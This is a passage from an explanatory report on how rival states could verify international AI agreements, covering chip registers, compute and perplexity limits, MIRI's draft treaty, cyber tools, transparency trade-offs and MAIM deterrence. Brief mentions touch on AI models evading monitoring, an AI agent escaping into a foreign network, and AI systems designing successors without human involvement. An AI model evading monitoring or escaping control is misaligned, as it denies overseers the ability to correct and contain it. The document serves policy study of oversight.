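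Each government starts by declaring its AI chips and the buildings that hold them, and the other compares the list with sales records, customs data and satellite images. Such checks are easier for advanced AI chips than for most goods because so few companies can make them. Some governments have asked for similar information at home. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and the location of very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union requires the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations to notify the European Commission.

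Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, compare serial numbers with the list and attach seals that break if someone moves the equipment. Undeclared sites are harder to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. Such a demand amounts to a public accusation, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

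AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, and their experience shows how hard it is to share what an inspector finds. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Two governments could likewise let an inspector see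 the evidence and report only the conclusions, but they would first have to find an inspector they both trusted.

Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, and a meter can show how much electricity it uses. Neither reveals whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Network traffic helps tell the two apart, because thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange large amounts of data. A device on the cables could measure the volume of traffic without reading it. Engineers could also slow the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve customers but the groups could not easily train a large model together. Training methods that need less communication would weaken both measures.

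Records of computation are more informative. As a model trains, its developer saves copies at intervals, along with the data used between one copy and the next. A checker picks some intervals at random, repeats the computation and sees whether it produces the next copy. If the developer has falsified a fraction $f$ of the intervals, the chance that $k$ checks will find at least one false interval is

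$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If 5 per cent of the intervals are false, 60 checks will expose the fraud about 95 per cent of the time. In a record with 1,000 intervals, that requires repeating only 6 per cent of the training. But the checker needs the model and its data, which developers guard most closely. One solution is to run the checks on a sealed computer that both sides have examined and that reports only whether the record is consistent. Even then, the checks cannot show how chips that were never on the list were used.

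Chips could also produce evidence themselves, by signing a statement of which software they have loaded or by showing roughly where they are through how fast they respond to a signal from a known server. Some AI chips can already sign such statements, mainly so that customers can trust a data centre they do not own. But a government that can keep a chip in its own laboratory for months is much better placed to defeat these features than a dishonest data centre. It may also distrust chips from abroad. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, to explain alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider sensors that attach to the outside of a chip and estimate how much computing it does. Both sides could inspect a simple sensor more easily than a modern processor.

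Employees sometimes reveal secret work that instruments miss. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave a British newspaper photographs of the country's secret weapons work. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years, so inspectors should not expect many others to come forward. California now protects employees of frontier AI developers who report serious dangers to the authorities, but an American or Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to the other country could be prosecuted as a spy. An agreement would have to make such reports legal and let inspectors interview staff in private.

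Baker and colleagues group more than 20 mechanisms into six layers, each meant to be enough to verify compliance by itself. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices and three on people. If three layers worked independently and each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5 per cent. The layers are not fully independent, though, because a secret data centre could defeat every method that starts from the list of declared chips.

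Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. This is encouraging, but it is a judgement about what determined governments could do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly assumes "substantial political will", which Washington and Beijing have yet to show. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists work still to be done, including exercises in which experts try to defeat a proposed system. Until somebody runs such exercises at a realistic scale, any value for $d$ is a guess.

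### How many chips a limit would catch

Computing power, or compute, is attractive to treaty designers because it takes up space and uses electricity. A training run of $C$ operations, on chips that each deliver $r$ useful operations a second for $t$ seconds, needs

$$N = \frac{C}{r\,t}$$

chips. For $10^{26}$ operations, $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and 90 days, $N$ is about 32,000. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, those chips draw some 45 megawatts. The figures roughly fit Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022 that can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second but manages perhaps 40 per cent of that in training.

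Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which data centres have been installing in large numbers since 2025, can perform about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, each delivers $10^{15}$ useful operations a second and draws roughly 2 kilowatts. The table also shows the effect of a tenfold gain in efficiency, where better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the operations.

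| Chips | Operations needed | Number of chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $10^{26}$ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| H100, after a tenfold gain | $10^{25}$ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| Blackwell | $10^{26}$ | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| Blackwell, after a tenfold gain | $10^{25}$ | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |

From the first row to the last, the power falls from what about 37,000 American homes use to what about 2,000 use.

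With better chips, such as Blackwell, a run of $10^{26}$ operations still breaks a limit of $10^{26}$ but is harder to detect by satellite. Better methods let a developer build the model that the limit was supposed to prevent without breaking the limit. Governments could respond by lowering the limit to $10^{25}$, but they would then have to keep track of every group of about 1,300 Blackwell chips. The unit also needs careful definition, because many chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* makes no adjustment for precision when it counts operations.

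Large sites also make limits harder to verify. Companies are now building data centres that draw about a gigawatt, enough for some 500,000 Blackwell chips. A 90-day run of $10^{26}$ operations would use less than 3 per cent of such a site's capacity, so nobody could detect it from the electricity bill. If the operator used every chip and lost nothing in coordinating them, the run would take a little over two days. Inspectors would need continuous records, because a run could start and finish between occasional visits.

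Recent disclosures suggest that training compute is already a poor guide to capability. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released this year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that a threshold of $10^{26}$ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of $10^{25}$ since June. The highest estimate for any model is about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI figures published by Our World in Data. About half of the notable models in that database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above or below a limit.

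*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called McCandlish's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that the word "most" leaves room for the most capable models to have used more compute. That is a fair point, and a limit of $10^{26}$ might still catch the very largest projects. But a permanent limit would catch fewer dangerous models every year, so any agreement would need a procedure for lowering it. Each reduction would reopen the bargaining and bring more data centres under inspection.

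### Choosing what to limit

Limiting what models can do, whatever compute they use, would avoid some of these problems. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such limits on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI developers would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, an idea OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

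Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each new piece of a text, such as a word or part of a word, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came, then over $N$ pieces

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a lower score is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of this score, called the loss. They usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

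Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. A limit on how low a model's perplexity may go could also stop an efficient developer that a compute limit would miss, because perplexity falls when better pretraining methods give a model more ability for the same number of operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a cap on pretraining loss.

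The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A cap could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting the more capable o3 through. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from elsewhere, although pretraining has since improved quickly again.

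Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a perplexity cap would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52 per cent of the pace of the best such models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

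Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily worsen the score without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. A single Z in the test would make its score infinite, because the model would have given that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones are likely. To catch them, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had concealed.

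The last objection is that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

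Larsen and colleagues add that companies under a cap would keep discovering better methods without using them. A rival could steal those methods, and a company that abandoned the agreement could apply them all at once. The problem would be worse between states, because each would have to worry about how far the other could jump ahead by withdrawing. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but they would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

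Constantin observes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a polite way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a proposal meant to start a discussion, but a limit would need those missing details to be verifiable.

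Rival states would find it especially hard to supply the missing checker. An inspector with power readings and a list of chips can at least estimate the largest training run a site could support. To check perplexity, the inspector would need to test the model itself on text it had never seen, and confirm that it was the model the developer had trained. Models also divide text into pieces of different lengths, so someone would have to convert the scores to a common unit. Kaplan's additional measures are the most informative about danger, but they would be the hardest for outsiders to check because they require still more access, including to the developer's research staff.

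### A treaty that starts with chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, drafted a complete international agreement in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the most dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely. People could keep using existing AI. Because MIRI expects the members to distrust each other, much of the draft is about verification.

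The agreement would work in several steps:

1. Members ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$.
2. They find and register their AI chips, and move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site.
3. Inspectors monitor those sites to check what the chips are doing, and track new chips as factories produce them.
4. Members prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
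5. Members respond to violations and to dangerous projects elsewhere, with measures that can go as far as force.

The ban on training starts at about a thousandth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra. This limit stops the largest runs and leaves a wide margin for better methods. The rule on clusters follows the same logic. Sixteen H100s, each delivering $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, would take almost five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, so a cheat could not reach that total quickly with one small, unregistered cluster. The same chips would reach the monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$ in about 18 days.

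The agreement would require a very broad inspection system. Sixteen H100s do about as much useful work as six or seven Blackwell chips, and many single servers hold more Blackwells than that. The agreement would therefore cover universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers. Governments would have to find unrecorded chips that had passed through several owners.

Without MIRI's proposed ban on research, scientists could keep reducing the computation needed to train a dangerous model until it fell below the compute limit. But research is much harder to observe than training. A few people can work out a better algorithm and test it on a small number of chips, so inspectors would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted work that uses the same mathematics, and many scientists would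 object to the intrusion.

MIRI accepts that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. Under it, the United States would have to give up its lead in AI, and China would have to admit inspectors to its most important computing sites. The draft is more useful as an estimate of what full verification would require. Governments that want a weaker limit could start with the register of chips, which almost every other check depends on, and leave out the ban on research, but their limit would then become less effective over time.

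### Why cyber tools are harder to inspect

An inspector looking for cyber weapons has almost nothing physical to count. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, took up about half a megabyte. By contrast, an AI training run of $10^{26}$ operations needs about 13,000 Blackwell chips for three months.

Inspection can also make a cyber weapon useless. Counting a missile does not make it less dangerous, but many cyber tools depend on a software flaw that the target does not know about. An inspector who sees the tool can identify the flaw and tell the target, who will repair it. A state that opened its cyber arsenal to a rival would therefore lose much of it. Arms control usually lets each side keep an agreed number of weapons while the other confirms the count, which is very difficult to arrange for cyber tools.

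No one could confirm that a state had destroyed a tool, either. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a bomber, but an engineer who deletes a program in front of them may already have copied it. To look for copies, inspectors would have to search the networks of intelligence agencies, and that access would also help them spy or prepare an attack. Even if they found a tool, they might not be able to tell whether it was for attack or defence.

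The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 faces some of the same difficulties. It bans the weapons but has no inspectors, and vaccine laboratories use much of the equipment that a weapons programme would need. A treaty banning cyber weapons could take the same form, but each government would then have to decide for itself whether to believe the others.

AI could make a few cyber operations easier to detect. Training a powerful hacking model, or running thousands of hacking agents at once, may take enough chips for inspectors to notice. Inspectors would have to look inside data centres because, as Baker and colleagues note, checks on public AI products would miss a model that a state used secretly for cyber attacks. A single copy of a trained model needs far fewer chips, and an operation against one power company might need only a few copies. No practical limit on chips would be low enough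 to catch that, so the company's own defenders would have to find the intrusion and work out who was responsible.

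## The case against relying on transparency

Inspecting a cyber weapon can make it useless, and sceptics of transparency think that most serious inspection has a milder form of this problem.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. This would explain why rivals keep paying for arms races when an agreement could give them the same result for less money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they find this incomplete because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side inspect.

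### Too little or too much

Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating. Let $d$ be the chance that they expose a secret weapons programme within a year, and $w$ the chance that the programme succeeds in that time. Let $G$ be what success is worth to the cheat compared with being caught, $c$ the cost of a year's work, and $V$ the value of the agreement, which the cheat loses if inspectors catch it or its new weapon gives it away. If we ignore the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, cheating does not pay when

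$$\bigl(w + d(1 - w)\bigr)\,V \ge wG - c$$

Suppose the agreement is worth 4 units to a state, a successful secret weapons programme is worth 20, and the work costs 1. If the programme has a 20 per cent chance of success within the year, inspections must expose it at least 69 per cent of the time to deter cheating. If it has a 10 per cent chance, 17 per cent is enough. Weapons that take a long time to build are therefore much easier to limit. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another".

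Inspections must also not reveal too much. If they expose serious weaknesses, the inspecting state may gain more by attacking, or by arming to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the agreement. The other state can foresee this and will refuse inspections. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies both conditions.

The table shows a hypothetical case. Inspections must catch at least 70 per cent of violations, and the inspected state will accept at most a 30 per cent chance that a strike guided by what the inspectors learned would cripple its programme.

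| Inspections allowed | Chance of catching a violation | Chance that a guided strike succeeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only satellites and spies | 30% | 10% | Reveals too little |
| One visit a year to declared sites | 55% | 25% | Reveals too little |
| Monthly visits to declared sites | 75% | 40% | Reveals too much |
| Any site at any time | 95% | 70% | Reveals too much |

No row meets both conditions, so these two states would go on arming even though both would prefer a deal.

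Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to want access, because the same office had hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he also had good reason to refuse. Senior American officials took his refusal as evidence that he had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is a bold claim, especially as Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, but it is easy to see how a complying state could look guilty.

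They find the same trade-off in arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. Britain resisted inspections of its forces in the 1930s partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The three cases matter because their arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how often the trade-off prevented a deal.

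### Data centres, model weights and hacking tools

The trade-off is worse for things that are small, quick to make, hard to tell from civilian goods or kept in the same place as other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the more closely a technology's civilian and military uses are integrated, the more likely an arms control inspector is to see something sensitive.

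Within AI, transparency is most promising for large data centres. Satellites can find them, so a state gives away little by declaring where they are. Letting inspectors inside is riskier because they may see how the site is protected, as Bucknall and colleagues warn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitors. This is meant to protect commercial secrets as well as military ones. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Such narrow inspections might satisfy both conditions for a limit on the very largest training runs, but they would miss smaller clusters.

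Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are harder to account for, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a developer could keep the weights inside one data centre, under security strict enough to convince other states that no copy had left. The developer could also encrypt them so that only certain chips could read them, although those chips might not be secure enough. Either way, the developer would have to show a rival how it protects its most valuable asset.

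Cyber tools may have no workable level of transparency. Coe and Vaynman contrast them with warships, which are large and look nothing like civilian goods. Inspectors would learn little of use without searching an intelligence agency's networks, and that search would reveal far too much.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the theory to AI and concludes that general arms control for AI is unlikely to succeed. But it argues that limits on developing superintelligence could work even if the balance between transparency and security were imperfect. One possible reason is that a state that expects to lose control of a superintelligence has less to gain from building one in secret. This makes $G$ in the formula smaller, so weaker inspections are enough to deter the state.

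### Could a check reveal only compliance?

A better inspection method can change the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to visit any Soviet or American missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed inspecting a single missile factory with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing technical details of the others. The sensor mattered because a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). American officials knew the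 Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the checks good enough, and the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

Supporters of verified limits hope to do something similar for AI, for example with a sealed computer that reports only whether a record of training is consistent. If such a device halved the risk from monthly visits, from 40 to 20 per cent, the third row of the table would meet both conditions. Shoker and colleagues make a related case for sharing test results, which can show a model's capabilities with less risk of revealing how its developer built it.

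*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds no AI equivalent of the nuclear methods that could detect a potential harm before it happened. Researchers are trying to read a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This objection is stronger against a promise about how a model will behave than against a limit on the number of operations used to train it.

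To answer the sceptics, supporters would have to test the same device in two ways. One team, with the resources of a government, would try to hide a forbidden training run from it. Another would try to use it to steal secrets. The device would have to pass both tests with the same settings, because engineers could easily make it pass one test at the expense of failing the other. Supporters would still need a way to find undeclared sites.

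Both sides would have to trust whoever monitors compliance to report violations honestly and keep everything else secret. This is true even if, as Coe and Vaynman suggest, a third party sees everything and reports only whether a state has complied. The inspectors in Iraq worked for a third party, the United Nations, and the CIA reportedly infiltrated them.

### A lead instead of an agreement

Better devices would not satisfy sceptics who think agreements address the wrong problem. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are racing because they want different world orders. They believe China is behind in frontier models and advanced chips, so slowing both countries down would help China. They also expect it to cheat. A nine-month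 US lead would survive a one-year pause if both sides kept their word, but it would be gone before the pause ended if China secretly carried on.

Dodge and Hochberg would instead use what the United States and its allies already control, such as chipmaking tools, chip designs and skilled engineers. They cite estimates that these advantages could last five to ten years. The strict export controls they want would also cover software and cloud access to chips. Washington could impose these controls without Beijing's consent and without trusting its claims. It could also tighten them whenever it found a gap, whereas changing a treaty would require reopening negotiations.

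The Trump administration shares the aim of staying ahead. It called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But it has not always favoured tighter controls. In May 2025 it rescinded a Biden-era rule on chip exports two days before it was due to take effect, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Dodge and Hochberg also complain that the 2025 plan mentions China only twice.

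Some of Dodge and Hochberg's evidence that nobody could enforce an AI agreement also counts against their own remedy, because it shows people evading export controls or trying to. They cite Singapore's fraud charges against three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through the cloud. Dodge and Hochberg reply that governments could enforce the controls much better, but supporters of inspection can say the same about inspections. The article discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing these examples, with editing by Dodge and Hochberg. The charges and the Reuters review are better evidence than that section's sweeping claim that checking on a hostile state is "almost impossible".

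Rivals can also narrow a lead by using the products that a company sells. Dodge and Hochberg think that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. A lead also offers no protection against accidents. If an American AI agent escaped into a Chinese network, export controls would not help either government work out what had happened.

### Why openness looks dangerous from Beijing

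Chinese officials and scholars worry instead that openness favours whichever side is stronger. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, states that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security. It describes openness about "intentions and policies" as the most useful kind at present and cites China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as an example.

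That passage is about nuclear weapons, but its reasoning could also apply to AI. If a country with a small arsenal reveals where its missiles are, a country with a large arsenal can more easily destroy them all. A country with fewer advanced chips than its rival might likewise hesitate to reveal where its chips are and how it protects them.

Cyber operations add to the suspicion. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes trust between China and the United States on cyber security as very low. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that the NSA had been attacking the country's National Time Service Center since 2022. Chinese strategists also worry that the United States could use its "hunt-forward" operations, in which US teams search other countries'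 networks for hostile hackers, for wider attacks on China. According to Jiang, Beijing sees the unilateral conduct of particular countries as the threat, rather than the technologies themselves.

American restrictions on technology make openness even less attractive to China. The white paper's opening, published by China Daily, complains of countries that have a "small yard with high fences" mentality and cut supply chains. The phrase refers to strict controls on a limited set of technologies. Most plans for verifying an AI limit begin with a list of each country's chips. An honest Chinese list could show American officials which chips had got past export controls and help them tighten those controls.

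The official position is weak because intentions are the hardest thing for others to check. A government could publish the same white paper whether or not it meant to keep its no-first-use pledge. China does disclose some actions that others can observe. It has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and it warned several countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, describes this as embracing transparency selectively, on China's own terms. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* notes that China's white paper avoids commitments on transparency.

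Chinese experts do not all agree, however. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* argues for managed competition "grounded in transparency and predictability". Tsinghua CISS, which published it, has also warned that openness about the most important strategic capabilities will be difficult in the near term, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects.

American critics suspect that Beijing wants talks mainly to object to export controls, and ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says they may be right. But if China sees those controls as a threat to its security, it is not surprising that it raises them in talks about security.

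Dodge and Hochberg and the Chinese sceptics both treat China as the weaker party, yet each thinks an agreement would favour the other side. Both could be right. A limit on AI development restricts the leader more, because the leader would reach it first. Disclosure may harm the weaker side more, because it has less to fall back on if its rival exploits the information. An agreement that combined limits with disclosure might be fairly balanced, but each government would have to accept the measure it likes less.

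### Equal promises, unequal effects

Two governments can make the same promise and face different consequences for breaking it. In the United States, employees, journalists and courts may expose a breach. In China, the state controls much more of what people can publish. Suppose other countries would learn of an American breach 80 per cent of the time and a Chinese breach 20 per cent of the time. If they would impose a penalty of 10 units for any breach they learned of, the expected penalty is 8 for the United States and 2 for China.

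Dodge and Hochberg go further and say American law and institutions would make the United States obey an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not. They see precedents in Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and in the Soviet record on arms control. A separate paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that Washington is reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process, so it often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped.

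Open societies are also easier to spy on. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, observes that China places fewer limits on domestic counterintelligence and can require its leading AI companies to help the state, while security at American laboratories has been lax. But Chinese companies are somewhat open too, since they increasingly release models that anyone can download and study.

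The legal part of this argument applies mainly to treaties. An American court would not normally enforce a voluntary norm, so a president could abandon one fairly easily. A free press also does not expose everything, particularly classified programmes such as the NSA operations that Snowden revealed.

Unequal openness is also a better argument against unverified promises than against inspection. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favoured inspections during the Cold War because it thought its own openness already gave the Soviet Union an advantage. Inspectors would have helped to reduce that advantage. But a closed state has more secrets to lose to inspectors, which is one reason the Soviet Union resisted them for so long. Closed states, which others most want to inspect, are therefore the hardest to persuade to accept inspection.

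### Deterrence by sabotage

Sceptics of agreements still need a way to stop a rival from building a decisive AI system first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each state watches the other's AI projects and sabotages any that looks like a bid for dominance, perhaps with cyber attacks at first and, as a last resort, with missile strikes on data centres. Since both sides expect this, neither should make such a bid.

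Under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it acts before a rival's project succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give one example of what would justify sabotage: a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty or trust. It could work even if the victim never found out who was responsible, because the deterrent is the prospect of losing the project.

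A state has to know what its rival is doing before it can decide whether to sabotage the rival's work. Arnold points out that a government might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that China was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or the government might miss a better training method that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though US intelligence agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years.

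The formula for judging whether a notice is honest also works for a warning from spies. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 90 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there was none. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is correct is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

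A government that acted on every alarm would attack an innocent project about two times out of three. The figures are invented, but even good intelligence will produce many false alarms as long as real bids are rare.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also expect deterrence to lead to verification, because states that fear sabotage will want to prove that their projects are harmless. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for more transparency about data centres, inspections, and checks that reveal only whether a project complies. Deterrence, the main alternative to agreements, therefore needs many of the same tools.

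It may also make those tools harder to introduce. Under MAIM, AI projects have to remain vulnerable, so an inspector's report could help a rival choose its target. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off in an extreme form, and it gives each state a reason to hide its projects and protect them better. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers whether fairly weak security might be useful because it would let rivals spy on each other, but notes that thieves could then steal the models. If states made their projects resistant to cyber attack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls a dangerously unstable situation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that states will respond if a rival races ahead, but doubts that they could monitor the proposed red lines or that sabotage would stop progress.

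### What sceptics would still accept

Much of this scepticism is about limits, and it leaves room for more modest steps. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal any information that it benefits from disclosing, with or without an agreement. A state often benefits from warning of a genuine accident, because it wants the other side to know that it is not under attack. Such a warning can be useful without data centre inspections.

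Coe and Vaynman also defend imperfect checks. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman argue that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, so a deal that required it might have been impossible.

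Jiang has little confidence in American intentions but still wants new hotlines for extreme emergencies, such as a cyber attack that paralyses a country's power or communications. He also proposes joint procedures for handling incidents with drones and spacecraft, possibly modelled on international investigations of air accidents. He wants both countries to reaffirm that humans control nuclear weapons, and to explore a promise not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks. He admits that these steps fall far short of verifiable assurances, but thinks that doing nothing would make the security dilemma worse.

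Dodge and Hochberg offer no such list, and they dismiss multilateral frameworks for governing AI as "a diversion at best". But they object to rules that would slow the United States down or spread its technology. A call to Beijing about an escaped agent would do neither if officials disclosed only what China needed to find the agent and shut it out.

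## Does knowing more about a rival slow a race or speed it up?

Limiting a notice to what the other side needs makes sense only if further details could do harm. Details showing that a rival is close behind, for example, could persuade a government to go faster. Most transparency proposals assume that a government that knows more about its rival will be less afraid and therefore more careful, which may be true if the rival turns out to be weaker or more cautious than the government feared.

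### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

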